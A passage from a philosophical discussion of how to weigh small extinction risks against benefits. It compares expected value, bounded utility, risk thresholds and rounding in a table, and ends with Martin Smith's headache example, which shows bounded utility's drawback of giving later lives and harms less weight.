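Huemer prefers to drop lexical priority and give important reasons great but finite weight. If avoiding certain extinction has weight W, avoiding a risk p of extinction has weight p × W. This is expected value, and it can handle small risks that add up. But if there is no limit to how good the future can be, a good enough future can justify any risk short of certainty.

*Bounded utility* adds such a limit. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, a modest future has a utility of 1, and no future, however good, has a utility above 1.01. Compared with a certain modest future, a gamble with extinction risk q is worth taking only if

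(1 − q) × 1.01 > 1,

so q must be below about 0.99 percent. No benefit can justify a higher risk, which is what the threshold view was meant to ensure. Below that level, the acceptable risk depends on the size of the benefit, without any sudden jump.

The limit also deals with repeated risks. Suppose a release carries a 0.5 percent risk of extinction and would otherwise raise utility from 1 to 1.008. Its expected utility is about 1.003, so the risk is worth taking. If the release succeeds, even the best possible second release with the same risk has an expected utility of only about 1.005, which is less than the 1.008 humanity already has. The agent stops because little is left to gain, and it doesn't need a record of past risks.

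Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is another moderate rule, but it violates Independence, while bounded utility satisfies all four axioms. In the second column of the table below, the future is otherwise worth 60, and in the third, a great future has a bounded utility of 1.008.

| Approach | Pay 5 units to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk? | Build at 5.01% risk or pause at 5%? | What it gives up |
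|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic leximin | Yes | Pause | Continuity |
| 1% threshold for each act | No | Pause | Independence, Continuity above the threshold, and Huemer's principle |
| 1% threshold for a whole plan | Only if the plan's total risk is above 1% | Pause | Independence, Continuity above the threshold, and judging each choice on its own |
| Rounding to the nearest percentage point | No, unless the total risk is at a rounding boundary | Build | Independence, and Continuity at the rounding boundaries |
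| Bounded utility | No, if 5 units is a noticeable loss of utility | Build | Lexical priority, and equal value for every additional life |

The last entry is a serious drawback. Martin Smith describes a bounded scale on which one headache has a disutility of 1, two have a total of 1½, three have 1¾, and so on. If a death has a disutility of 2, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But the tenth person's headache counts for only 1/512 as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much.

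These numbers also work badly when there is risk, because they would make it acceptable to take a 49 percent chance of killing someone to prevent one headache. We could raise the disutility of a death to 2 million, so that preventing one headache justifies only a risk below 1 in 2 million. But then preventing every headache on Earth couldn't justify a risk of 1 in a million, because all those headaches together still count for less than twice as much as one.

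Similarly, on a bounded scale, a future with a trillion happy people may count as almost as good as one with a thousand times as many. And if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's survival could add almost nothing if the universe already contained many thriving civilizations. People who want bounded utility to protect humanity therefore need to apply the limit to humanity's future alone, and explain why happy lives elsewhere don't count towards it.
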